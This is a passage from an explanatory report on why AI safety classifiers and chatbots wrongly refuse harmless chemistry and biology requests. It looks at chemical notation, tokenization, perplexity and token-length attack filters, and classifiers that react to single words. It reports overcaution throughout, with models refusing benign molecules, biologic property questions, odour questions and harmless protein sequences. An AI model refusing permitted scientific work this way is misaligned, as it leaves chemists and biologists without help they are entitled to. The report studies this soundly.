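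Notation affected the refusal rate, but the notations did not rank in a consistent order. Averaged over the models at high effort, one notation raised refusals by about 15 percentage points for one controlled category and lowered them by about 7 points for another. The smaller shift is three or four molecules per model in a category of 50, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Changing the notation can also cause a safeguard to miss a real hazard.

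Those shifts all concern controlled substances. For benign molecules, the paper mostly reports averages over the four notations. The only figure it gives for a single notation is that Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, refused about 95% of benign SMILES prompts. Its average over all four notations was between 92% and 96%, depending on effort, so notation can have made little difference. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused no benign molecules, so notation made no difference for them either. It could matter more for a model with a refusal rate between these extremes, such as Fable 5, but the paper doesn't break down that model's results by notation. The best-designed test of the question therefore hasn't yet answered it for harmless substances.

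To rank the models, Wang and colleagues use an "alignment index", calculated from the SMILES prompts alone:

A = √(c × q)

Here c is the share of benign prompts that the model answers, and q is its refusal rate on controlled substances, averaged over the categories. Muse Spark refused nearly every controlled substance, so q is close to 1, but c is only about 0.05. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, close to the published index of 23%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 85%, followed by Fable 5 at about 84%.

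The index gives higher scores than Youden's J. A model that refused half of all requests at random would have a J of 0 but an index of √(0.5 × 0.5), or 50%, so scores in the eighties are less impressive than they look.

### Answers that break off

The published refusal rate also leaves out partial disclosures, which are answers that broke off midway. Leaving them out makes sense for a nerve agent, where a partial answer is a different kind of failure. But a chemist asking about a harmless molecule is still blocked when the answer stops midway. If b is the share of answers that broke off and r is the published refusal rate among the rest, the share that ended in any kind of block is b + (1 − b) × r. For Fable 5 at low effort, that is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.26, or about 50%.

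| Model | Effort | Clean refusals, as published | Broke off | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | low | 92% | 8% | 93% |
| | medium | 96% | 11% | 96% |
| | high | 96% | 14% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5 | low | 26% | 32% | 50% |
| | medium | 35% | 13% | 43% |
| | high | 39% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | low | 3% | 21% | 23% |
| | medium | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| | high | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 8% | 4% | 12% |
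| | medium | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| | high | 6% | 0% | 6% |

The last column is approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over the four notations. By the published rate, Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests when it thinks longer, but counting both kinds of block, it stops slightly fewer. The extra effort mainly shifts refusals to before the answer starts. GPT-5.5 appears to have almost no false alarms in the third column, but in the last column it blocks between one in eight and one in four harmless requests.

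All three authors work at Onepot AI, a company that automates small-molecule synthesis and uses language models to plan it. Refusals interfere with this work. The benchmark is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the judgment that all 50 molecules are benign.

### Counting rings in a biologic

A separate part of onepot-Bench 0 consists of 800 questions about the properties of a molecule given as SMILES, such as its weight, its number of rings or the chemical groups it contains. None of the questions involves making anything, and a chemist could work out every answer from the string. Fable 5 refused 38 of them (4.8%) at low effort, 60 (7.5%) at medium and 75 (9.4%) at high.

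Most of these refusals concerned biologics, a class of drugs that includes peptides and proteins. With refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 scored 60% on the biologics questions at high effort. When Opus 5 answered the refused questions in its place, the score rose to 95%. Biologics account for 160 of the 800 questions, so the 35-point gap corresponds to about 56 questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 5 got right. On the easiest questions, about small molecules, the two scores were the same.

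Every question used SMILES, so the notation can't explain why the biologics were treated differently. Their strings are unusually long, because SMILES writes out every atom of a large molecule, and the length might have triggered the refusals. Fable 5 or its classifier might also have recognised the molecules as biological. The second explanation fits the launch policy of blocking nearly all biology. It also fits another result in the same paper, in which Fable 5 at high effort refused every peptide in a set of designer drugs, also written as SMILES. Nobody has tested long strings of ordinary chemistry against short strings of biology, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

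The number of refusals nearly doubled as the effort setting rose, even though the string and the question stayed the same. A tester who compares two notations at different effort settings, or on different dates, could easily mistake a change like this for an effect of the notation.

### One smell question, two verdicts

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) includes a harmless question whose verdict changed with the notation. The researchers wrote 1,010 questions about odours and asked each one twice, once with compound names and once with SMILES. They were testing whether models reason from a molecule's structure or merely recall what people have written about it, so refusals were a side finding.

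In one task, models had to decide whether each of 175 compounds has a smell. Claude Opus 4.6 refused the question about one hazardous compound when given its name, but answered correctly when given its structure. Makri and colleagues suggest that the name set off a safety filter. Opus 4.6 refused both versions of the question for a second compound, and at its highest effort setting it also refused a question about a pesticide. Claude Opus 4.5 and the models from other companies refused none of these questions.

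Knowing whether a poison has a smell helps people design protective equipment and investigate exposures, but it doesn't help anyone make the poison, so the refusals look like errors. However, the change of verdict involves a single compound, and Makri and colleagues don't report repeating the question, so it could be chance. The model's correct answer when given the structure also doesn't show that it recognised the compound, because half of the compounds in the task have a smell and a guess would be right half the time.

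On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 28 of the 80 questions about which smell receptors a molecule activates, with replies to the effect that it couldn't determine them. Software that searches replies for refusal phrases might count all 28 as safety refusals, even though they expressed a lack of knowledge.

### Proteins as strings of letters

A protein can also appear in a request as its raw sequence, with one letter for each amino acid. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three Claude models to act as a biosecurity screen and allow, flag or refuse each of 844 such sequences. Of these, 482 came from toxins used as safe stand-ins for more dangerous agents, and 362 were benign. The models could also decline to take part, which Ali and colleagues counted separately from the verdicts.

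| Model | Declined, benign sequences | Declined, toxin stand-ins | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 of 362 (37.6%) | 399 of 482 (82.8%) | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 of 362 (6.6%) | 368 of 482 (76.3%) | 0.70 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the third model, never declined to take part.

In the J column, a refusal counts as a block. Ali and colleagues object to reading refusals as judgements of the sequence, because refusals can correlate with hazard even when the model has screened nothing. Still, something in the system distinguished the two groups, and did so fairly well for Opus 4.8. A classifier that reacted only to long runs of capital letters would have declined both groups about equally often.

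These rates don't isolate the effect of notation. The team never asked about the same proteins by name or by UniProt accession, and the screening task itself indicates to the model that some of the sequences may be dangerous. A biologist who pastes in a sequence and asks what it does might get a different response.

The rate for Opus 4.8 also varied between runs. In a smaller run on 200 of the same sequences, it gave no verdict for 18 of 100 benign ones. If it had behaved identically in the larger run, 18 of its 24 refusals would have been on those 100 sequences. Sonnet 5 was steadier, giving no verdict for 37 of 100. Ali and colleagues asked each question once per run, and they acknowledge that the companies change the models behind these services. In an earlier measurement, they recorded that the provider's usage-policy filter had blocked the requests to Opus, so at least some blocks came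 from outside the model. The team is presenting its own rule-based screen as an alternative, which gives it a reason to emphasize the models' unreliability.

Haiku 4.5 returned "refuse" for a benign sequence on the ground that it contained two invalid codes, B and Z. Both are valid amino acid codes. B stands for either aspartic acid or asparagine, which some laboratory methods can't tell apart, and Z does the same for glutamic acid and glutamine. Ali and colleagues treat this as a rejection of malformed input rather than a judgement about danger, but the user would still have been refused because the model misread valid notation.

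Newer models have handled raw sequences with hardly any blocks. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (November 2026), Mungall and Joachimiak gave four models ordinary annotation tasks, such as finding the working parts of a protein or saying whether an enzyme is still active. Google's Gemini 4 Neon answered 541 of 542 questions. The other question, which asked the model to continue a sequence, triggered a safety block. That sequence was a control made by shuffling a real protein's amino acids, so it had no intended meaning, like the commit hashes in Anthropic's warning to developers.

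Mungall and Joachimiak report no safety blocks for the three Claude models, including Fable 5.2, but they may have missed some. Their first scripts retried a question up to three times if the output wasn't in the right format and kept only the last attempt, so a refusal followed by an answer would not have been recorded. For six of the 2,854 recorded Claude calls, the log lists a second model besides the one requested, which could be a fallback or have another cause.

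Even allowing for that, the difference from Sonnet 5's 37.6% is large. The models and dates differ, but the task may matter most, because one team asked what a protein does and the other asked whether it was dangerous. On this evidence, a raw sequence doesn't usually trigger a block by itself.

### Why the string could matter

A verdict on a substance depends on facts about it, such as its uses and toxicity. Saadi and Wang found that seven models could identify the uses of far more drugs from their names than from their structures, and traced this gap to the models' internal activations. They asked a question using a drug's name, copied the activations from one layer, and inserted them into a run of the same question that gave only the drug's SMILES string. At each model's best layer, this closed 76% to 100% of the gap in the probability of the right answer. Activations copied from a different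 drug made the right answer less probable.

If a guard model depends on notation in the same way, it could encode the fact that a compound is a common painkiller but fail to use it when the compound appears as a code. A cautious classifier with a low threshold might then block the request for lack of evidence that it is harmless. A name carries the opposite risk because the model associates it with what people have written about the substance, including accounts of poisonings. Each notation would produce its own false alarms, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found no fixed order. But nobody has yet run the activation experiment on a safety classifier.

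The gap between notations is smaller in stronger models. In the smell benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.7% with names and 33.8% with SMILES, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.0% and 59.6%. Notation may therefore affect small guard models more than these tests of large models suggest. But even large models have trouble with SMILES, which *ChemInsight* (2026), a benchmark of separate chemistry skills, identifies as a major bottleneck.

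How a model splits a string into tokens may add to the problem. A system that looks up the molecule before judging it would depend less on what the model can recall from the string.

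## Does the way text is split into tokens cause false alarms?

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Common English words usually have their own token, but most chemical strings don't, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces that often don't correspond to any part of the molecule. A guard model might well misjudge a string split this way. Researchers have documented this splitting thoroughly, but nobody has shown that it causes false alarms.

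### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is one of the most common ways to build a vocabulary. It starts from single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large body of training text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. The tokenizer then splits each new string into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

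Suppose, to use invented counts, that the training text contains only "the" (50 times), "then" (20), "and" (15) and "ethanol" (10).

| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | New token | "ethanol" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 80 | th | e / th / a / n / o / l |
| 2 | th + e | 70 | the | e / th / a / n / o / l |
| 3 | a + n | 25 | an | e / th / an / o / l |
| 4 | the + n | 20 | then | e / th / an / o / l |

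The first count is 80 because "th" occurs in "the", "then" and "ethanol" (50 + 20 + 10).

Xanthene, the parent compound of a family of dyes, has a rare name. The tokenizer starts with x / a / n / t / h / e / n / e. The first two merges produce x / a / n / the / n / e, and the other two produce x / an / then / e. Two of these four tokens are English words, and none has a chemical meaning here. In "ethanol", "an" marks single bonds between the carbon atoms, but its appearance in "xanthene" is an accident of spelling.

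Real vocabularies are thousands of times larger, but they can produce similar results. *ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025) shows that a widely used tokenizer, built with a close relative of BPE, splits the painkiller acetaminophen into ace / tam / ino / ph / en and chlorofluorocarbon into ch / lor / of / lu / oro / carbon.

The training text causes this more than the method does. In *Chemical Names Standardization Using Neural Sequence to Sequence Model*, Zhan and Zhao (2019) trained BPE on chemical names for a program that converts informal names into systematic ones. BPE split 4-bromo-6-methoxyquinaldine into 4-bromo / -6-methoxy / quinaldine, about where a chemist would. The program got 23.6% of the names exactly right when it worked character by character and 54.0% with 5,000 BPE merges. Using 20,000 merges brought no further gain.

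### How many pieces a molecule becomes

In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens the tokenizer of Meta's open Llama 3 model uses for SMILES strings. With its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the median string in their collection came to 41 tokens. After they added 17,795 tokens, most of them frequent SMILES fragments, the median fell to 10.

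The solvent toluene, for example, is written `Cc1ccccc1`. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts this into Cc / 1 / cc / ccc / 1, which splits the ring's six carbons across three pieces. In the extended vocabulary, toluene is a single token. Kalamkar and colleagues compared the two tokenizers on the collection that had supplied the new tokens, so the gap is probably smaller for unfamiliar molecules.

Even tokenizers trained only on molecules differ in where they cut. Heidenreich (2026), in *Where to Cut, How Deep*, compared BPE with Unigram, which works in the opposite direction by starting with a large pool of candidate pieces and discarding those that contribute least to describing the training text. Both methods started from the same basic chemical symbols and trained on the same molecules. In each of 22 matched comparisons, at most 16.1% of the pieces learned by either method were learned by both.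 Unigram also cut new molecules into 29% to 41% more tokens than BPE.

For 80% to 99% of molecules, though, Unigram cut everywhere BPE did and also made further cuts. Heidenreich trained no language models, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better for any task. It does show that a token count, such as 41, depends on the tokenizer as well as the molecule.

### What a better vocabulary improves

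Kalamkar and colleagues further trained a small Llama 3 model on chemistry and general text, once with the old vocabulary and once with the extended one. The first four rows below count exact answers. The last two give F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1.

| Task | Test items | Original model | Trained, old vocabulary | Trained, new vocabulary |
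|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | 4,062 | 2 | 201 | 2,507 |
| Turn a systematic name into SMILES | 2,993 | 1 | 139 | 1,695 |
| Turn SMILES into a systematic name | 2,993 | 0 | 7 | 171 |
| Turn SMILES into a formula | 2,993 | 21 | 357 | 77 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 2,860 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Predict a drug's toxicity | 144 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The new vocabulary helped on most tasks, and greatly on some, but the largest gains came where the model had to write SMILES. A model that needs ten tokens to write a molecule has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that needs forty. A safety classifier only has to read SMILES, and on tasks that involve only reading, the results are mixed. The new vocabulary doubled the score for side effects but made the model much worse at working out formulas. On toxicity, the task closest to judging a hazard, it only brought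 the model back to about where it had been before any extra training.

*ChEmbed* offers a second comparison. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues adapted a search model to the chemical literature and put 900 chemical tokens into unused slots in its vocabulary. They tested it with 5,000 questions, each written from one paragraph in a collection of 69,457. A question scores 1 if the model ranks that paragraph first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on down to tenth place.

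The original model averaged 0.781. Training on chemistry text with the old tokenizer raised the average to 0.879. With chemical tokens added, three training schedules gave averages of 0.869, 0.878 and 0.882. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training text, and two of the three versions with chemical tokens did slightly worse than the chemistry-trained model with the old tokenizer. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues say these results don't establish a consistent benefit from the added vocabulary.

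The new tokens had a clearer lead on a different test, in which the model had to find descriptions of compounds that play a given role, such as blocking a particular clotting factor. Average precision, which is higher when the right descriptions rank near the top, was 0.203 with the old tokenizer and 0.315 with the new one. However, the model with the new tokens was also trained on a different schedule, with only those tokens trained at first and the whole model afterwards. The team didn't run this test with either of the other two schedules, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the vocabulary and how much from the schedule.

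The results on sorting chemistry texts into categories are more relevant to safety classifiers, although the categories had nothing to do with safety. Accuracy was 80.7% with the old tokenizer and 80.6%, 80.9% and 81.7% with the new one, a difference of one percentage point at most. The original model, without any of the chemistry training, scored 83.8%.

A molecule's token count is also a weak predictor of how well a model will handle it. In *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models*, Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024) trained 18 small chemistry models from scratch with 11 tokenizers and tested them on 13 prediction tasks. Two families of tokenizer that pack SMILES into long pieces did worse than the usual approach of one token per atom. They had no token for many of the rarer atoms and marked them as unknown. These unknown tokens made up 18.9% of their output on one standard collection.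 Wadell and colleagues' own tokenizer splits SMILES more finely than the usual approach, yet models that used it did as well or better.

### Fragments that harmless and hazardous names share

Suppose that a classifier's training examples contain many names of dangerous compounds, all cut into scraps. If one scrap turns up often in those names and seldom in the harmless examples, the classifier may learn to raise its score whenever the scrap appears, even in the name of a shampoo ingredient. (Whole words can act as cues in the same way.)

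A single token can have two chemical meanings. Wadell and colleagues found that ChemBERTa, a chemistry model, uses the token "Sc" both for the metal scandium and for a sulfur atom bonded to a carbon. This ambiguity occurs more than half a million times in PubChem, a public database of compounds. The researchers call its effect on results unclear, but note that ChemBERTa performs well anyway. A language model uses the surrounding tokens to interpret each token, so it can usually learn which meaning applies. A guard model can do the same if its training includes enough chemistry.

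A better vocabulary could make this problem worse. Many of the tokens that Kalamkar and colleagues added stand for functional groups, clusters of atoms that give a molecule its typical behaviour, such as the carboxylic acid group found in aspirin and thousands of other compounds. If a group were common among the hazardous compounds in a classifier's training data, the classifier would learn to associate it with hazard more easily from a single token than from five fragments. Harmless compounds with the same group would then get higher hazard scores.

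Splitting text into better tokens also can't help with CAS numbers and UniProt accessions, which are only labels. Giving each label its own token isn't feasible either, because PubChem holds more than 100 million compounds and Llama 3's vocabulary has room for only 128,000 tokens in total.

### Tokens that training rarely touched

A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts whenever the token appears. A rare token gets few adjustments, so its embedding may be close to meaningless. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) lists domain-specific terms among the usual sources of these under-trained tokens and warns that such tokens can trigger erratic behaviour.

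Some evidence suggests a link between under-trained tokens and errors. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) compares cases where a small change in tokenization greatly changed performance with cases where a large change had little effect. The first group contained tokens with smaller embeddings, a sign that they had received little training. This is a correlation, and the paper presents under-trained tokens as one possible explanation.

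Under-trained tokens also come from different kinds of text in different models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines three programming models. In StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens came from variable names and parts of them. Variable names resemble scientific identifiers in that people coin both for narrow purposes. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most under-trained tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts. None of this work involves a safety classifier or chemical notation.

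Fragmentation and under-training are nearly opposite problems. A name split into pieces like "ph" and "en" consists largely of well-trained tokens, because those pieces occur in many ordinary words. Under-training affects rare pieces that the vocabulary stores whole, and extending a vocabulary adds more pieces of that kind. Heidenreich guards against this by checking that at least 95% of the learned pieces occur 100 times or more in the training text. Kalamkar and colleagues kept merging pairs until none occurred more than three times, so the rarest of their new tokens may have had very little training.

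### Filters that treat improbable text as suspicious

Some filters ignore what a request means and flag text that doesn't look like normal language. Researchers proposed them because some attacks on chatbots contain machine-generated gibberish or encoded text. Many of these filters use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

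Here t is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. The sum runs over all the tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 1,000 if it gave every token a probability of one in a thousand. The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used the small model GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts and 1,400 machine-generated attacks. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than attacks did. High scores were typical of short prompts that contained code, mathematical expressions, irregular symbols, misspellings or languages other than English. Chemical notation shares several of these features,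 but the study gives no false positive rate for any single category.

Alon and Kamfonas solved most of the problem by also taking length into account, because the attacks were long and many of the improbable ordinary prompts were very short. Considering length would help a chemist who types a single CAS number, but it might not help one who pastes in the SMILES string of a large molecule, which is both long and improbable.

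*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports false positive rates for two filters run on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test set for chatbots. One filter scored the whole prompt. The other scored it in windows of ten tokens and flagged it if any window exceeded the threshold. The researchers set each threshold at the highest score in a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter.

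| Model that calculated perplexity | Flagged, whole prompt | Flagged, ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

These rates are for everyday instructions, and Jain and colleagues report no separate figure for technical text. They considered the rates too high for a filter that rejects whatever it flags, and suggested using perplexity only to decide which prompts need a closer look. The windowed filter would probably flag scientists' prompts more often than the whole-prompt filter, because one unreadable identifier in a long, plain request barely changes the average for the whole prompt but can fill a window by itself.

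Better tokenization wouldn't necessarily reduce these false alarms. Perplexity is an average per token, so a string with the same total probability has a higher perplexity when it is split into fewer tokens. If a model gives a string a total probability of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the perplexity is 10 when the string is split into 12 tokens and 10,000 when it is split into 3. A model with more chemistry training would give the string a higher total probability and therefore a lower perplexity, but that improvement would come from the training rather than the tokenization.

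Another kind of filter depends directly on how text is split into tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects encoded text by its average number of characters per token. Tokenizers learn their merges from ordinary text, so they split encoded text into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan encoded each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways. The threshold that best separated the originals from the encoded versions was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer. It correctly classified at least 99.7% of all the prompts, original and encoded.

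Encoded texts made up more than four fifths of that collection, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary prompts. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, overall accuracy was 99.8%, which means about 240 errors. If all the errors fell on ordinary prompts, the false positive rate would be 1.2%. The prompts came from seven public collections, none devoted to chemistry.

This filter would probably flag the SMILES string for toluene. The string has nine characters, and Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into five tokens, or 1.8 characters per token. The threshold for Llama 3.2, which has the same vocabulary size, is 2.71. Zychlinski and Kainan also propose checking text in short windows, such as five tokens, to catch encoded passages inside normal prose. The toluene string would fill a window of that size. They found that Chinese and Arabic also confused the filter, so they added a second tokenizer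 to recognise non-Latin scripts. That correction wouldn't exempt SMILES, which uses Latin letters and common symbols.

It isn't known whether any major AI company uses a filter of this kind. Anthropic's warning about commit hashes suggests that its classifiers also flag text that looks disguised, but a classifier can learn to do that from examples, without measuring perplexity or counting characters.

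### The missing experiment

Testing whether tokenization causes false alarms would require training two safety classifiers that differ only in their tokenizers and giving both the same harmless scientific requests. Their thresholds would have to be set so that both catch the same share of hazardous requests. Otherwise, one might produce fewer false alarms simply because it flags fewer requests overall. No published study appears to have run this experiment.

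The design is feasible, because *TokSuite* (2025) has applied it to general language models. The project trained 14 models identical apart from their tokenizers and tested them on altered text in five languages and several technical fields. In technical text, trivial formatting differences sometimes made performance collapse. However, the models weren't safety classifiers, and the tests measured correct answers rather than false alarms.

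Indirect evidence suggests that tokenization is not a main cause. If fragmentation alone caused the refusals, the notations that break into the most tokens should be refused most often, but Wang and colleagues found no consistent order among notations. Many recorded false alarms also involve ordinary words. For example, Fable 5 refused nearly all of the rare disease cases even though they listed symptoms in plain English.

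The benzene ring results from Saadi and Wang also suggest that models can read fragmented strings. Their models' weakness with SMILES was in recalling facts about the drug. Saadi and Wang greatly reduced this weakness by training each model to respond to a SMILES string as it already did to the drug's name, and they describe no change to the tokenizer. Fragmentation could still have made the link between string and drug harder to learn, since a molecule spread over 40 tokens gives the model no single token to connect with what it has learned about the drug.

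Tokenization is therefore an unproven cause of false alarms, and a poor explanation for most of those on record. It is most plausible as a cause in filters that measure perplexity or characters per token, because a long SMILES string or hash can resemble an attack regardless of what it refers to. For classifiers that judge meaning, a developer would do better to examine the training text first, since it accounted for 9.8 of the 10.1 percentage points *ChEmbed* gained in its main search test.

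## Do classifiers react to single words instead of the request?

Researchers have good evidence that single words cause false alarms, but not that tokens do. Nearly all of the evidence on words concerns everyday vocabulary, such as "kill" or "ignore". There is much less evidence for the names of compounds and proteins.

### Filters that match letters

The oldest content filters compare text with a list of banned words. When AOL, then a large American internet provider, launched in Britain in 1996, its filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up because the town's name contains a four-letter obscenity. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one user that AOL now spelled the name "Sconthorpe". Such errors are still called the Scunthorpe problem.

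*Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes searching for strings inside longer words as much more dangerous than searching for whole words. A filter that searches inside words could flag "assay", the standard laboratory word for a test that measures a substance in a sample, because it begins with a commonly banned word.

Filters can also misfire on whole words. In October 2020, the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology held its annual meeting on an online platform whose ready-made profanity filter blocked "bone", "sexual" and "Hell", according to Vice's *A Profanity Filter Banned the Word ‘Bone’ at a Paleontology Conference*. When a tyrannosaur expert mentioned the Hell Creek Formation, a famous source of dinosaur fossils, the filter replaced "Hell" with four asterisks. Smithsonian magazine's *Hypersensitive Profanity Filter Censors ‘Bone’ at Paleontology Conference*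 also lists "pubis", "stream" and "beaver". The filter blocked the surname Wang but not Johnson, although both are slang for "penis".

"Bone" has a vulgar sense, which the filter could not distinguish from the one a palaeontologist intended. The head of the company that ran the platform admitted that the filter was "too tight", and its programmers removed words from the list as attendees reported them. That repair works for a word list because someone can read the list and delete an entry, but a trained classifier has no such list to edit.

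### How training produces the same fault

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Suppose a developer has 5,000 requests labelled harmful and 5,000 labelled harmless, and 420 of them contain the word "toxin".

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "toxin" | 400 | 20 |
| Doesn't contain it | 4,600 | 4,980 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A classifier that ignored the word and had nothing else to go on would get about 210 of the 420 wrong. One that labels every request with "toxin" as harmful gets only 20 wrong. Training changes the classifier in whatever way reduces its errors, so the word acquires a large weight. In one of the simplest kinds of classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, that weight is the logarithm of how much more common the word is among harmful examples:

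w = log[(400/5,000) / (20/5,000)] = log 20 ≈ 3.0

A word that is equally common in both groups has a weight of 0.

A guard model can read whole sentences, so it could learn to tell a question about antidotes from a request for a recipe. But that skill would correct at most 20 more examples out of 10,000, so training does little to develop it. If the developer adds 380 harmless requests that contain "toxin", the word appears in 400 harmful and 400 harmless examples, and its weight drops almost to zero. A classifier that judged by the word alone would get 400 of those 800 wrong, so learning to read the rest of the sentence would now prevent many more errors.

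In the original data, "toxin" is a spurious feature, a cue that was correlated with the label in training but doesn't make a request harmful. The developer may miss the fault when testing the classifier on more data of the same kind, because the shortcut is right 95% of the time on that data. The fault will show up at a toxicology institute, where hundreds of requests a day contain the word and almost none are harmful.

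In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to spot toxic (abusive) comments. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

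As in the invented example, they added harmless text to balance the identity terms most overrepresented in toxic text, using 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on test sentences built around identity terms and barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding 4,620 random passages instead lowered AUC on the identity-term sentences to 0.946, so the benefit came from the choice of text, not the quantity. The gain was modest but required no change to the model.

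### Harmless questions with alarming words

Chatbots later showed a similar fault. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Llama 2, run with Meta's original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal drugs. It also refused outright ten of the 25 questions that asked only for a definition, such as what LSD is.

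Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model is too sensitive to certain words. But the words can't be the whole explanation. Without the standing instruction, the same Llama 2 model refused 14% of the same questions outright, including only one of the 25 definitions, so the instruction must have affected how strongly the model reacted to alarming words.

Guard models now do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents one that wrongly flags 4.8% of the test's harmless prompts, about 12 of the 250. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a small guard beats the far larger Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 on XSTest as a whole. Part of the progress may come from familiarity with the test, which has been public since 2023, and developers have begun to train on related material. The training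 data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, includes 11,035 harmful prompts listed as "XSTest unsafe".

A good score on XSTest is also weak evidence of how well a guard handles chemistry. The guard may have learned that "kill" is harmless in "kill a Python process" without learning anything about organophosphates, a class of compounds that includes both common pesticides and nerve agents.

### One added word

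XSTest's questions differ in many ways besides their alarming words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, isolated the effect of a word by inserting one unrelated word, from a list of 99 associated with harm, into otherwise unchanged prompts. They tested eight open models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time, adding one of these words at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

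Those 130 prompts came from a collection labelled harmful, so the additional refusals aren't false alarms. In a smaller test on harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues added each of ten words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than matched neutral words did.

Whether this counts as reacting to the word instead of the request is debatable. In 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, and a harmless question followed by a slur is less clearly harmless. The model may have misread the request rather than ignored it. However, in the earlier test, the same model could often pick out the word that didn't belong when Zhang and colleagues asked about it in a separate chat, yet it still refused those prompts more often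 with the word than without it.

### Why the crossed design supports causation

In ordinary traffic, people who write "bomb" may also ask for worse things, so a link between the word and refusals wouldn't show that the word causes refusals. To address this, Zhang and colleagues combined each of 96 prompts with each of 24 word pairs, making 2,304 combinations. Each pair has a harm word and a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" and "garden".

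For each combination, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations just before it began its answer, once with the harm word at the end of the prompt and once with the neutral word. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the request itself and the oddity of a stray word at the end. The difference for prompt p and word pair w splits into four parts:

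D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average over all combinations, A(p) is how far prompt p departs from μ, B(w) is how far word pair w departs from μ, and I(p, w) is the remainder. Each real difference is a long list of numbers, but an invented example with single numbers shows the arithmetic.

| | bomb / garden | illegal / compass |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 |

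The average of all four cells is 3, so μ = 3. Prompt 1 averages 4, so its A is +1. "Bomb" also averages 4, so its B is +1. For prompt 1 with "bomb", μ + A + B = 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which equals the cell's value, so I = 0.

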